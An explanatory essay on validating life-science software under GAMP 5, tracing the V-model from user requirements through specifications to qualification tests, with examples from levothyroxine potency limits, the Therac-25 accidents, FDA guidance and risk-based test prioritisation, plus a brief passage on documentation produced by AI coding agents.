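# GAMP 5, the V-model and AI-generated code: tracing business requirements to test evidence in life-science software

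## What it means to validate software in drug making

GAMP 5 (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice) is a guide to the computerised systems that companies use to make, test and study medicines. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), a professional body, published the first edition in 2008 and the current, second edition in 2022. Companies use the guide when they need to validate software, which means showing with records that it is fit for its intended use. Validation centres on a chain of records that starts with what the business needs, continues with a description of what the software will do, and ends with the software itself and its test results. Engineers usually draw this chain as a letter V.

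### A potency limit

Levothyroxine tablets replace a hormone in people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. In October 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened their potency limits, requiring every product to keep between 95 and 105 percent of its labelled strength until its expiry date. The previous range, typical of most drugs, was 90 to 110 percent. FDA (2007) put the number of patients at more than 13 million. Some products were losing strength quickly on the shelf, and *Questions and Answers on Levothyroxine Sodium Products* reports that the endocrinologists on FDA's advisory committee agreed unanimously that the 10 percent loss usually allowed could have consequences for patients.

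*Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), part 211 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a laboratory to measure the strength of each active ingredient before a manufacturer releases a batch of any drug. It also requires the manufacturer to reject any batch that misses its specification. Today, an instrument measures the sample, and software converts the reading into a percentage of the labelled strength, compares it with the limits and records a pass or a fail.

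If the software applies a wrong conversion factor and passes a weak batch, patients get less hormone than their doctors prescribed. Such tablets can reach the market. Major Pharmaceuticals has recalled levothyroxine in strengths from 25 to 150 micrograms because some tablets may contain less of the hormone than the label states. AARP's *Thyroid Medication Recalled Due to Potency Issue* reports that the FDA put the recall in Class II, which means that harm is likely to be temporary or reversible and that serious harm is a remote possibility. Tablets that are too strong can do more harm. In August 2026 the California Board of Pharmacy relayed a recall of one lot of a related thyroid medicine, and its notice lists chest pain, heart rhythm disturbances and, in pregnant women, miscarriage among the possible effects. Neither account attributes the problem to software, but a faulty calculation in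 the release test would expose patients to the same risks. An error that fails a good batch reduces supply. The FDA gave manufacturers two years to meet the tighter limit so that patients would not run short.

### The parties and the system

The rule on batch testing is one of the "good practice" rules for making, testing and studying medicines, which the industry abbreviates as GxP. The x stands for the area a set of rules covers. For example, good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers production, and good clinical practice covers trials in people.

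The regulated company, called the regulated user in European documents, holds the legal duty under these rules. A supplier is anyone who sells it software, writes code for it or runs a system on its behalf. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU's GMP guide on computerised systems, calls for formal agreements that set out each supplier's responsibilities, and treats the company's own IT department the same way.

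US law requires drug manufacturers to have a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject materials, procedures, specifications and finished batches. The unit must review the production records before a batch leaves. Software can undo these decisions. The software vendor Ofni Systems has reposted an FDA warning letter, a formal notice that a firm has broken the rules and must correct the violation. In it, the FDA cited a company whose business database allowed batches to carry the status "unrestricted", meaning free for distribution, after the company had rejected them.

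Inspectors visit the site and ask for evidence. Many work for agencies that belong to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose *Good Practices for Computerised Systems in Regulated “GXP” Environments* (2007) directs them to examine the regulated company's risk assessment, specifications, acceptance criteria and test reports. The company must be able to produce all of these, whoever wrote the software.

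The definition of a computerised system varies slightly between documents. The European Commission's definition covers software and hardware that together perform certain functions. GAMP 5, as quoted in GMP-Verlag's *What is a computerised system?*, adds the functions being controlled and the associated documentation. The FDA's definition is the broadest and also includes people and written procedures. A broad definition, which includes the people, procedures and process that the software serves, is more useful for the potency test, because an analyst who enters the wrong sample weight will get a wrong result even if the code is correct.

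### Verification and validation

Validation means showing, with documented evidence, that a system is fit for its intended use. Verification means checking that a piece of work meets its specification. A system that passes one usually passes the other, but if the specification is wrong, a system can meet it and still be unfit for its intended use.

A hypothetical supplier wrote the specification for a laboratory system before 2007, with potency limits of 90 and 110 percent. The programmers built exactly that. The testers entered 89, 90, 110 and 111 and got the right verdict each time, so the software passed verification. A levothyroxine manufacturer then installed it under the tighter rule, and the software wrongly passed a batch at 92 percent. More testing against the specification would not have found the fault, because the software met the specification. To find it, somebody had to compare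 the specification with the laboratory's needs.

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) gives a similar example. A manufacturing execution system is software that guides production and generates the master record, the approved instructions that every batch must follow. A company can show that the system meets all its specifications and still have wrong calculations in the master record. Without validation for the intended use, the agency warns, "you cannot know if your workflow runs correctly."

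The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Computer scientists often use "validation" for checking that software meets its requirements, which is close to what a drug company would call verification, and many textbooks use the two words interchangeably. The FDA complained about this in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance for medical device makers that drug companies also read. According to the guidance, no one can test a program of any size exhaustively, so validation means building a "level of confidence" in proportion to the risk. It also warns that testing that finds no errors may only have been superficial.

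Confidence in validated software can also be lost when the software changes. The agency analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those, the defect was introduced by a change made after the product first went on sale. The figures are old and concern devices, but they explain why the industry talks about a validated state, which lasts only while the evidence for a system matches what is running and which even a small code edit can end.

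### The records and the V

Auditors expect a system's validation file to contain a fairly standard set of documents. The *GMP Audit Manual Data Governance and Data Integrity* (2018), from the industry consortium Rx-360, lists user requirements; functional, configuration and design specifications; procedures for use; and testing.

A user requirement is a statement of what the business process needs the system to do, such as keeping a batch outside its potency limits from reaching release. The draft revision of *Annex 11* that European regulators and PIC/S published in 2025 asks for requirements that describe the functionality the company has automated and relies on. ISPE's *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems* objected that the text should start from the business process and leave functions for later. ISPE's position is stronger, at least for failures like the one in the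 levothyroxine example, because a list of functions can be complete and accurate and still leave out what the laboratory has to decide.

The functional specification describes what the system will do to meet the user requirements, and the design specification describes how the programmers will build those functions. A test runs the software under known conditions, with inputs and expected results written down beforehand, and records what happened.

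A trace link is a recorded connection between two of these artefacts, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. The trace matrix is the table or database that holds all of a system's trace links. In a simple matrix, each requirement has a row, and the columns list the specification sections that address it and the tests that cover it.

A reader can trace the matrix from requirements to tests to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested. Tracing back from the design or the code to the requirements also reveals functions that nobody asked for, and the FDA's 2002 guidance recommends this backward trace to find where the requirements are insufficient. Under the draft Annex 11, a test case that traces to no requirement or specification does not count towards validation.

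The left arm of the V-model runs down from the user requirements to the functional specification and then the design specification, each more detailed than the one above. The code or configured product sits at the bottom of the V. The right arm runs back up through the tests, each level with the document it is checked against. The lowest tests check individual pieces of software against the design specification. The next tests check the system's functions against the functional specification. At the top, the company tests the whole system against the user requirements in the setting where people will use it.

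A horizontal trace link joins each specification to its test. Trace links also run down the left arm, from each requirement to the part of the specification that answers it. PIC/S describes the upper two horizontal links in its 2007 guide, without drawing the figure. It calls testing the system against the functional specification operational qualification (OQ), and testing it against the user requirements performance qualification (PQ). PQ is done in the system's operating environment, together with the drug-making process that the system controls.

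The levothyroxine system with the old limits would pass at the lower levels of this figure and fail at the top, but only if the user requirements contained the correct limits. If the requirements contained the old limits of 90 to 110 percent too, every line across the V would connect two documents that agreed, and the trace matrix would show no gap.

Few systems need every level. A company that buys a standard package writes much less than one that commissions its own code, and GAMP sorts software into categories to help companies decide which levels they need.

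### Law, official guidance and industry guidance

The binding text requires less than the usual paperwork suggests. Section 211.68 of the US regulation allows a company to use computers in drug production if it checks them under a written programme, controls who can change master records and checks inputs and outputs for accuracy. How often and how closely it must check inputs and outputs depends on the system's complexity and reliability. The section does not mention user requirements, a trace matrix or a V-model. In another letter that Ofni Systems has reposted, the FDA cited a firm under this section because it had never validated the custom software that calculated drug concentrations and produced the labels for customers' vials. The FDA also enforces the duty to test strength. In a warning letter, the FDA (2025) cited a maker of over-the-counter drugs for releasing products without adequate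 tests of their active ingredients.

Official guidance provides the detail. In the EU, the law is a set of directives on GMP, and the European Commission's Annex 11 describes itself as guidance for interpreting them. Annex 11 asks for user requirements to be "traceable throughout the life-cycle". The FDA marks its guidance as nonbinding and explains that "should" means a recommendation. Its 2002 document does not favour any particular life-cycle model, including the V-model. For software in device production, FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025) sets out a newer, risk-based approach. RAPS's *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* notes that it replaces one section of the 2002 document.

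GAMP has less formal standing than any of these. It is voluntary industry guidance. ISPE's *What is GAMP®?* says it is not a "prescriptive method or a standard" but offers approaches and tools for practitioners. A company may legally validate its systems in some other way.

GAMP is voluntary, but companies have practical reasons to follow it. The 2007 PIC/S guide for inspectors is not mandatory for industry either, but it recommends GAMP for help in drafting user requirements and has a chapter on validation by GAMP's software categories. An inspector who trained on that guide will know what a GAMP file looks like. A company that uses another approach has to explain why its evidence is as good, and many would rather produce the familiar documents.

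### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task described in ordinary language and carries it out on the files of a software project. It reads the existing code, edits it, runs tools and tests, and revises its work based on the results. When it finishes, it reports that the task is done, usually with a summary of what it changed.

The rules and guides assume that a person wrote each artefact, including the code, knew what it was for and could answer questions about it. The FDA's 2002 guidance values a complete design specification because it spares the programmer "ad hoc design decisions" and holds the code to the agreed design. It also warns that "self-validation is extremely difficult" and recommends that people with no part in the design do the checking. The PIC/S draft expects a company that relies on a supplier's validation work to be able to explain the documents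 from its own site, with the supplier's help if needed.

A coding agent can write the functional specification, the code, the tests and the trace matrix in a single session, with no trace links missing. An inspector who opened the file would find all the records the V-model requires. It is unclear how much these records prove about the software's fitness for use when no person wrote them and perhaps no person has understood them.

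## From the first V diagrams to GAMP 4 (1979 to 2007)

Software engineers drew the V-model to control the cost of mistakes in large projects. More than a decade later, drug manufacturers adopted it to organise their evidence for inspectors.

### The cost of late corrections

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American aerospace and defence contractor TRW, studied how large software projects spent their money. In *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*, Boehm (1979) arranged the stages of a project in a V. He defined verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?", and engineers still quote these definitions. He argued that both should begin while the project still consists of documents.

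The argument is about cost. A mistake in a requirements document takes little work to correct while the document is all that exists. Once programmers have built on it, somebody also has to change the design, code, tests and manuals, and after delivery the supplier has to repair every installed copy. Boehm collected figures from large projects at companies including IBM and TRW. In the worst cases, a requirements error cost about 100 times as much to fix after delivery as during the requirements work. On small projects the ratio was closer to 5. *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (Boehm, 1984) recommended ways to find problems early, including cross-referencing, in which a reviewer builds tables that connect the parts of the specifications, much like a trace matrix.

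Paul Rook, a British engineer, was more concerned with management. Companies were imposing structure and discipline on their programmers, hoping to develop software more efficiently and make it more reliable. Rook (1986) argued in *Controlling software projects* for controlling the whole process with similar structure and discipline. His V has specifications descending on the left and integration and testing rising on the right, so that a manager can judge progress by finished, reviewed documents.

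In the later 1980s, the West German defence ministry commissioned the V-Modell, a standard for suppliers. The V also stands for *Vorgehensmodell*, or procedure model. The standard set out which documents and checks a contractor had to deliver, and it covered project management, quality assurance and version control as well as development. The premise was that a customer who cannot watch software being written can still control the supplier by prescribing the records it must produce. Drug companies would later use GAMP in much the same way.

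Boehm's cost claim has held up only in part. In 2016 Tim Menzies and colleagues tested it on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes did not consistently take much more effort than early ones. Those projects all followed one disciplined method, which may have kept late errors small, so the result does not rule out large ratios elsewhere. It does show that "100 times" is not a general law. The study also measured engineers' effort, which is a small part of the cost when a fault in a release test leads to a drug recall. Checking requirements early is therefore still worthwhile for drug software, even if late programming fixes take about as much effort as early ones.

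The V was never very accurate when read as a timetable. Zelkowitz (1988) compared data from 13 large NASA projects with the waterfall model, in which each phase finishes before the next begins, and found the model unrealistic. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (2003) documents that many teams were already building software in repeated small cycles in the 1970s and 1980s. Boehm also had doubts, and later wrote that many projects had run into serious trouble by going through their phases in the wrong order. These problems don't affect the horizontal lines of the V, because a team can pair each requirement with the test that checks it even if it writes both in the same week or revises both ten times.

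### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documented six such overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Only 11 machines were in use, according to Feitelson's lecture of the same title about the paper.

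Two of the faults show how hard such errors are to find. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake, noticed, and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine was still setting its magnets and did not register the correction, so the screen showed an electron treatment while part of the machine remained set for X-rays. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two simultaneous tasks finishes first.

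The fault in Yakima, Washington, was in a counter. The program was supposed to check the position of the equipment in the beam whenever a certain variable was not zero. The code added one to this variable on each pass instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could start the beam with the equipment out of position.

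An earlier model, the Therac-20, also contained the first of these faults, but it had independent hardware interlocks that shut off the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. The manufacturer had removed most of these interlocks from the Therac-25 and relied on software. Yet its first safety analysis left the software out, and when accidents began, investigators looked only at the hardware, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*. Leveson and Turner found little documentation of the software's specifications or a test plan. The company had done most of its testing on the complete machine and very little on individual pieces of code.

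The manufacturer had neglected the lower levels of the V-model. Tests of a whole machine are unlikely to include an eight-second correction or the 256th pass of a loop, but a reviewer could have found the second fault in minutes by reading the counter code. A trace matrix alone would not have helped, because it could have linked the requirement to deliver the prescribed beam to a passing test without showing a gap.

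The case is less typical than its fame suggests. Leveson and Turner noted that coding errors are unusual and that most computer-related accidents come from requirements errors, such as omissions and conditions nobody planned for. No authority officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson's account in *Medical Devices* relies on partial information about how the company developed and managed the software. Three decades later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson still found engineers overconfident in software. Where hardware backups remain, software often controls them too.

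### Inspectors take an interest in drug software

The FDA had turned its attention to software in drug factories before the first overdose from Therac-25, which became the standard warning about software in medical devices. Its *Computerized Systems in Drug Establishments* (1983) told inspectors how to examine a computer that ran a steriliser, tracked quarantined materials or calculated laboratory results. Inspectors were to identify the programs that mattered most to product quality, then find out who had tested them and how.

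Much of the advice is still sound. Inspectors were to ask whether tests covered the worst conditions the system would meet. For example, a program with room for only two lots of an ingredient might record a third under the second lot's number, making the batch record wrong without any visible failure. The manufacturer had to revalidate after program changes and keep the evidence on site. A supplier's certificate of suitability did not count as evidence.

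Other advice came from experience with physical equipment. The FDA recommended at least three test runs for both hardware and software. Repeated runs show whether a steriliser's temperature varies, but a program given the same inputs will usually produce the same answer each time, right or wrong. Repetition can expose some timing faults in software, but testing with different inputs will find far more faults.

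The agency also let companies reduce manual checks if they validated their software. Its rules required a second person to check each ingredient added to a batch, but a computer could replace that person if the company showed that the computer gave the same assurance. If a company had validated that a program could not skip or incorrectly perform any step from A to Z, people needed to document only the first and last steps. ISPE's *Computers & Data Integrity in Drug Manufacturing* describes the same reduction in checks for computerised processes. Validation was now replacing human checks, which is a strong reason to want good evidence for it.

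FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.100 Computerized Drug Processing; CGMP Applicability to Hardware and Software* (1987) applied the agency's existing rules to computer systems by classing hardware as equipment and application software as records, such as standard procedures or master production records. Companies therefore had to control programs much as they controlled their written instructions.

### The GAMP group

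British drug manufacturers sold to the United States, so FDA inspectors visited their plants too. *Happy 30th Anniversary to the GAMP® Community of Practice!* (Wyn, 2021) traces GAMP to several inspections in the late 1980s and early 1990s that showed companies how much the agency now expected. In 1991 David Selby of Glaxo formed a group with colleagues from Wellcome, ICI Pharmaceuticals and other firms to agree on good practice. Tony Trill, an inspector at the British medicines regulator, suggested the name.

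The group first wrote guidance for suppliers. A supplier that built control systems for many industries might know little about GMP, but the drug company would have to defend the supplier's work to an inspector. Members received the first Supplier Guide in March 1994, and the group published it a year later. A second version followed in 1996, with material added in response to comments from the FDA and the European Commission, according to *Celebrating 25 Years of GAMP® Americas* (Stockton, Vuolo-Schuessler and Wakeham, 2025). The third, in 1998, ran to two volumes and included guidance for users as well as suppliers.

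GAMP joined ISPE in 2000 and released GAMP 4 in December 2001. The new guide extended the scope from manufacturing to all GxP work, and Stockton and colleagues note that it had more on the user's responsibilities and on running a system once it was in use. It was also very specific. ISPE's *GAMP 4 to GAMP 5 Summary* (2008) lists example procedures for writing user requirements, functional specifications, hardware designs and software designs, along with guidelines for supplier audits, testing and a requirements traceability matrix. A company could adopt an example procedure with few changes, which probably helped make validation files look alike across the industry.

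### The GAMP 4 chain, level by level

PIC/S reproduced the GAMP 4 version of the V in its guide for inspectors. This V has three levels of specification on the left, the system build at the bottom and three "qualifications" on the right. The levothyroxine release test can serve as an example at each level.

The regulated company starts with the user requirements. Each one needs its own identifier, must not conflict with the others and must be objectively verifiable. For example, a tester can objectively verify "The system prevents the release of a levothyroxine batch below 95 or above 105 percent of labelled strength", but not "The system handles potency results appropriately".

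The supplier or the company's own developers then write the functional specification. It might state that the system calculates potency from the instrument reading and the sample weight, compares the result with stored limits and locks the release function if the result falls outside them. The company reviews and approves the specification. With a purchased package, the functions already exist, so the company compares them with its requirements and decides what to configure or change.

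The design specifications describe the hardware and software in enough detail to build them. They might name the database table that holds the limits and the module that calculates the percentage. They might also specify when the module rounds, because a result of 94.96 percent fails if the system compares it with the limit directly but passes if the system first rounds it to one decimal place.

During the build, developers test individual units of code, then test them in combination. PIC/S recommends reviewing the code before formal unit testing and repeats Boehm's argument that an error found during integration costs much less to correct than one found later. Under GAMP 4, the regulated company had to make sure somebody reviewed the source code adequately, even if the supplier did the work.

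Installation qualification (IQ) checks the installed system against the design specifications. The tester confirms that the right version is on the right server, with the specified settings and connections. IQ doesn't include tests of the code itself, which a software engineer would expect to see opposite the design specification in the diagram. In this scheme, those tests are part of development, often at the supplier's site, and a drug company might know of them only through an audit.

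Operational qualification (OQ) checks the functions and should include tests at boundary values. A tester enters readings that should give 94.9, 95.0, 105.0 and 105.1 percent and confirms that the system locks release for the first and last. The supplier normally drafts these tests and may run some of them at its factory before delivery.

Performance qualification (PQ) tests the system against the user requirements. Analysts weigh real samples, run the instrument and follow the written procedure in the laboratory where they will use the system. The regulated company is responsible for these tests, because only it knows the process. The tests can reveal, for example, that analysts routinely enter the weight in the wrong unit, which no functional test would show.

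The three qualifications take their names from process validation, where engineers used them for equipment such as sterilisers and tablet presses. In 2002 the FDA accepted them as one legitimate way to organise testing at the user's site, but it observed that many software professionals might not understand the terms well and avoided the terms in the rest of its guidance. PIC/S raised a more serious concern, that IQ, OQ and PQ give only limited assurance for critical or complex systems, particularly about hidden functions and code, so confidence also has to come from how the developers worked.

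Companies did not have to do all of this for every product. GAMP 4 sorted software into five categories, which PIC/S reprinted for inspectors.

| GAMP 4 category | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating system | Records the version and tests it indirectly through the application |
| 2. Firmware, stored permanently in a device | Records the version and any configuration, calibrates the instrument as necessary and verifies operation against user requirements |
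| 3. Standard package | Records the version, verifies operation against user requirements and considers a supplier audit for critical, complex uses |
| 4. Configurable package | Records the version and configuration, verifies operation against user requirements and normally audits the supplier for critical, complex uses |
| 5. Custom software | Audits the supplier and validates the complete system |

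The guide treated custom firmware, and custom code added to a configurable package, as category 5. One large system could span several categories, in which case PIC/S advised companies to judge the risk of the whole application.

### Software changes and recalls

By the time of GAMP 4, regulators had some figures on where software failures came from. The FDA's 2002 guidance on validation attributed 7.7 percent of device recalls (242) to software. In 192 of these, or 79 percent, a change made after the first release had introduced the defect.

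The agency had described in its 1983 inspection guide how this happens. An operator revises the directions on a drug label, accidentally deletes the line "100 ml" and retypes it as "150 ml". The proofreaders check only the directions, because nothing else was supposed to change, and the wrong volume goes into the master copy.

Software makes such accidents more likely, because distant parts of a program can share code. Suppose a programmer is asked to tidy up a monthly report and changes a rounding routine that the potency calculation also uses. The change can alter which batches pass. The FDA therefore wanted companies to analyse the effect of every change on the whole system and then run regression tests, which check that vulnerable parts nobody meant to change still work.

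Trace links help to choose those tests only if they describe the current version and extend to the code. A matrix that runs from requirements to tests would show the potency requirement and its test, but not that both depend on the rounding routine. Besides tracing code back to design, the FDA recommended tracing code to the risk analysis and tests to the code they exercise. Keeping these links current by hand takes a lot of work, and a company that updates them only before inspections loses most of their value.

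The recall figures support this advice less directly than the industry sometimes assumes. They do not show that a change is riskier than a first release, because a product has one first release and may have dozens of later changes, and the FDA did not report how many changes caused no trouble. Recalls also omit faults that companies caught before shipping and faults that nobody noticed. The agency also did not report whether the companies behind the 192 recalls had kept their trace links current, so the figures cannot show how many recalls better tracing would have prevented.

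Trends in recalls are also hard to interpret. MD+DI's *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic* describes a rise in software-related device recalls between 2010 and 2015, but recalls could have risen simply because more devices contained software, even if quality stayed the same. There is even less evidence for drug production, where a fault in a laboratory system may be recorded as a recall for low potency, with no mention of software.

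The 2002 guidance has lasted better than its figures, and the FDA has since replaced only one section of it.

### Part 11 and the paperwork

In 1997, part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations took effect, setting the conditions under which the FDA would accept electronic records and signatures in place of paper. Companies had to control access, link each signature to its record and keep an audit trail, an automatic history of who created, changed or deleted data and when. They also had to validate their systems to show that they were accurate, reliable and consistent, and that they could detect invalid or altered records.

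These are sensible conditions for a system that stores potency results. The problem was that companies and many FDA staff read the rule as covering almost any computer that handled a required record, including word processors, spreadsheets and systems installed long before 1997. Older systems often lacked an audit trail and had no surviving design documents. PIC/S noted that firms often had to consider upgrading, replacing or retrospectively validating them. Retrospective validation meant writing down requirements for a system already in use, reviewing its error and change history and adding tests. The resulting documents could fill every box in a V diagram even though the system had been built without them.

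The FDA narrowed its application of the rule in 2003 with a guidance document, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures: Scope and Application*. The agency acknowledged concerns that a broad reading would restrict the use of technology, raise costs beyond what it had foreseen and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. It would now apply part 11 to fewer records. The rule would generally not apply, for example, if a company used a computer only to produce paper records and relied on the paper. The FDA also said it did not intend to enforce part 11's specific requirements for validation, audit trails, record retention and copies, and it exempted most systems in operation before the rule took effect, under certain conditions.

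Neither the regulation nor the older rules beneath it changed. Section 211.68 still required a laboratory that released levothyroxine by computer to check the accuracy of its calculations. The FDA recommended that companies base their validation effort on a documented assessment of how a system could affect product quality, safety and the integrity of records. A word processor used only to write procedures would need no validation. GAMP 4 already included a guideline on risk assessment, and GAMP 5 would make risk the basis for deciding how much of the chain a system needs.

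## GAMP 5 and the chain from requirement to test (2008)

GAMP 4 gave companies a standard set of documents for each kind of software. In 2008 ISPE replaced it with GAMP 5, subtitled *A Risk-Based Approach to Compliant GxP Computerized Systems*. The new guide kept the V-model and most of the software categories, but recommended focusing effort where a failure could harm patients, spoil a product or corrupt data.

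The guide starts from five key concepts. A company should understand its product and process before it judges the software. It should manage each system throughout the system's life, within the company's existing quality system. It should scale the work to the system, and use science-based risk management to decide how much is enough. It should also rely on its supplier's documents and tests where they are good enough. Scilife, a software vendor, notes that ISPE left these concepts, the life cycle and the risk process unchanged in the second edition of 2022.

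### Four phases

ISPE divides a system's life into concept, project, operation and retirement phases. In the concept phase, a company identifies a need and considers ways to meet it. For example, a laboratory that has decided to stop calculating potency in a spreadsheet might compare a packaged product with custom code. It does not need detailed requirements yet.

The V-model applies to the project phase. The company plans the validation, assesses the supplier and agrees on the specifications. The supplier or the company's own developers build or configure the system, and testers check it. The phase ends with a summary report and the handover of the system for use. By then the company should also have written and checked its procedures for running the system, according to ProPharma Group's *GAMP® 5 Concept 2*.

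Companies can produce all of these documents but in the wrong order. Uzzaman (2003), in *Computer Systems Validation*, observed that firms often approved their specifications only after the system was in its final form. A specification written that late describes what the programmers built, including any mistakes, so tests against it will nearly always pass.

Operation usually lasts much longer than the project. The company backs up data, controls access, deals with incidents, manages changes and periodically reviews whether the system is still in its validated state. Many laboratories' systems were in this phase when the FDA tightened its levothyroxine limits. This changed the requirement for software that was still the same as when it passed its tests.

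A company retires a system when the technology ages or the business process changes. It may still need the old potency results, because tablets from those batches are in pharmacies and patients' homes. GAMP 5 therefore has appendices on moving data to a new system and on archiving it.

### How the V grows with the software

GAMP 5 dropped category 2, firmware, and kept the other numbers. Companies now put firmware in whichever of the remaining categories fits it.

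| Category | Example | Specifications | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Operating system, database engine | A record of the version and settings | Installation checks, then indirect testing through the applications |
| 3. Standard | Software for a temperature logger | User requirements | Tests against the user requirements |
| 4. Configured | Laboratory information management system (LIMS) | User requirements, functional specification, configuration specification | Tests of the configuration, the functions and the user requirements |
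| 5. Custom | Potency calculation written for one laboratory | User requirements, functional specification, design and module specifications | Tests of the modules, their integration, the functions and the user requirements |

A category 3 system needs a V-model with only one level. McDowall (2008), in *Validation of Spectrometry Software*, describes a single document that can hold the whole validation of such a system. One such system is software for battery-powered devices that record the temperature of drug shipments. A column beside the requirements lists where the company checks each one, either in the supplier's calibration certificate or in a test later in the document.

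Category 4 adds the company's own settings. A LIMS can compare a result with limits, but someone has to enter the limits and choose what happens when a result falls outside them. The configuration specification records these settings. The V-model for category 4 can still be adjusted. For spectrometers, McDowall leaves out the functional specification and adds a technical specification for the hardware. The user requirements then have to be detailed enough to replace the functional specification.

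For category 5 software, the company needs the full V-model because nobody has used the code before, so there is no record of how it behaves.

When a customer buys a standard product, the supplier does the work at the lower levels of the V. A maker of pharmaceutical machinery describes this work in ISPE's *Achieving & Maintaining GAMP 5 Compliance*. The company had written the control software for a tablet press and for a laboratory machine that granulates and coats, and it wanted to supply both as category 3. Its engineers assessed each software module and rated about 20 percent as high risk. Programmers had written nearly all of those from scratch for the new machines, so part of the standard product would be as new as custom code. Before relying on the short V, a customer therefore has good reason to ask how the supplier tested the new parts.

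The categories are also a rough guide to how likely software is to fail. Reid, Wyn and colleagues (2025), in *Removing the Frustration from Functional Risk Management*, advise against taking them literally. Twenty lines of custom code (category 5) may be less likely to fail than the elaborate configuration of a company-wide business system (category 4).

### From severity to depth of testing

Under GAMP 5, a risk assessment determines how thoroughly each part of a system is tested. The company can first exclude whole modules that do not affect patients, products or GxP data, often including the finance module. It then assesses the functions in the remaining modules one by one or in related groups.

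Each assessment needs a failure scenario. Reid and colleagues complain that many companies write "software/configuration error", which describes a cause but not the harm. For the levothyroxine release test, a useful scenario is "the system accepts a batch whose potency is outside the limits".

Process owners then rate severity. Reid and colleagues suggest high for a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, medium for an indirect effect and low for a negligible one. Technical experts rate the probability of failure once they know the design. The starting rating is low for unconfigured standard software, medium for configured software and high for custom code. The two ratings together give a risk class, with class 1 the most serious.

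| Severity | Low probability | Medium probability | High probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Class 2 | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Medium | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| Low | Class 3 | Class 3 | Class 2 |

The next rating is detectability, which GMPSOP's *Guidance for the use of Risk Assessment in Validation* defines as the likelihood that someone will notice the fault before it does harm. Detectability is high if there is an automatic check or a procedure specifically for this failure, medium if a careful reviewer of the data would find it, and low if probably nobody would. For this rating, high is better. Risk class and detectability together determine the priority.

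| Risk class | High detectability | Medium detectability | Low detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Medium priority | High priority | High priority |
| Class 2 | Low priority | Medium priority | High priority |
| Class 3 | Low priority | Low priority | Medium priority |

For the potency test, the severity of a failure is high because patients would take tablets of the wrong strength. If the laboratory has commissioned custom code for the calculation, the default probability of failure is also high, though an expert might argue for medium because the code is short. Either rating, combined with high severity, puts the failure in class 1. If the analysts rely on the system's result, detectability is low and the priority is high.

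The laboratory could lower the priority to medium by having a second analyst recalculate every result by hand, which would make detectability high. But it would have to confirm that the analyst recalculates each result and doesn't just sign the form.

In the grids, a failure with high severity is never lower than class 2, and class 2 with low detectability always gives high priority. If a failure would be serious and nobody would notice it, its probability therefore makes no difference to the priority. For a function like the potency verdict, a laboratory could not reduce testing just because it bought a mature package that has thousands of users and hardly ever fails, as laboratories sometimes argue. Somebody would also need a way to detect the failure.

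The machine maker's assessment includes a case like this, a software module that writes production recipe settings to an archive and the audit trail. The module was mature, so the team rated its probability of failure low. But wrong values could go unnoticed unless someone searched the audit trail for them, so it got high priority. The team tested it by entering recipe data and comparing them with both records. The function that turns off the lubrication pump got medium priority, because excess oil could contaminate the product but an operator would probably see it. The test was to switch off the pump and check that no oil came out. A wrong colour on the machine's signal lights had low priority and got no test beyond the usual ones.

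In the same 2003 issue of ISPE's journal as Uzzaman's article, the GAMP Forum linked the earlier GAMP 4 version of this method to specific kinds of test. Positive tests check that the system does what it should, and negative tests check that it doesn't do what it shouldn't. For custom software with high vulnerability, the Forum suggested comprehensive positive tests, negative tests wherever the assessment had found a weakness, and a detailed review of the riskiest code. For the potency function, this would mean testing that the system accepts a good batch and rejects batches just outside the limits, and reviewing the few lines of code that calculate and round.

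The machine maker called its priorities objective because the team had agreed on the rating scales beforehand. Agreed scales make ratings more consistent, but a team can consistently underestimate a risk. A method from GMP Publishing multiplies the GAMP category by a score for GxP relevance and accepts a simple functional test if the result is below 5. This looks more precise but is arguably worse, because category numbers are labels and software in category 4 is not four times as risky as software in category 1.

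Reid and colleagues think many risk assessments are pure paperwork. Some companies finish them after approving the design, when nobody wants to change it. Others write "to be tested in functional and acceptance testing" beside every risk, so the testers have to work out again what could go wrong. A useful assessment gives the testers a specific failure to look for.

### One requirement from top to bottom

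The instruction to keep levothyroxine "between 95 and 105 percent" is incomplete for a programmer because it has no rule for rounding the result.

The *General Notices* (2009) of the US Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes official quality standards for medicines, give a rule for rounding a result before comparing it with a limit. The laboratory rounds the final result to as many decimal places as the limit has, looking only at the next digit. A digit of 5 or more rounds up, and anything less rounds down. A rounded result equal to the limit passes. The laboratory should not round intermediate values for use in later calculations. With a lower limit of 98.0 percent, for example, 97.95 becomes 98.0 and passes, while 97.92 becomes 97.9 and fails. EDQM, which publishes the European Pharmacopoeia, gives the same rule for the deciding digit but states it in significant figures.

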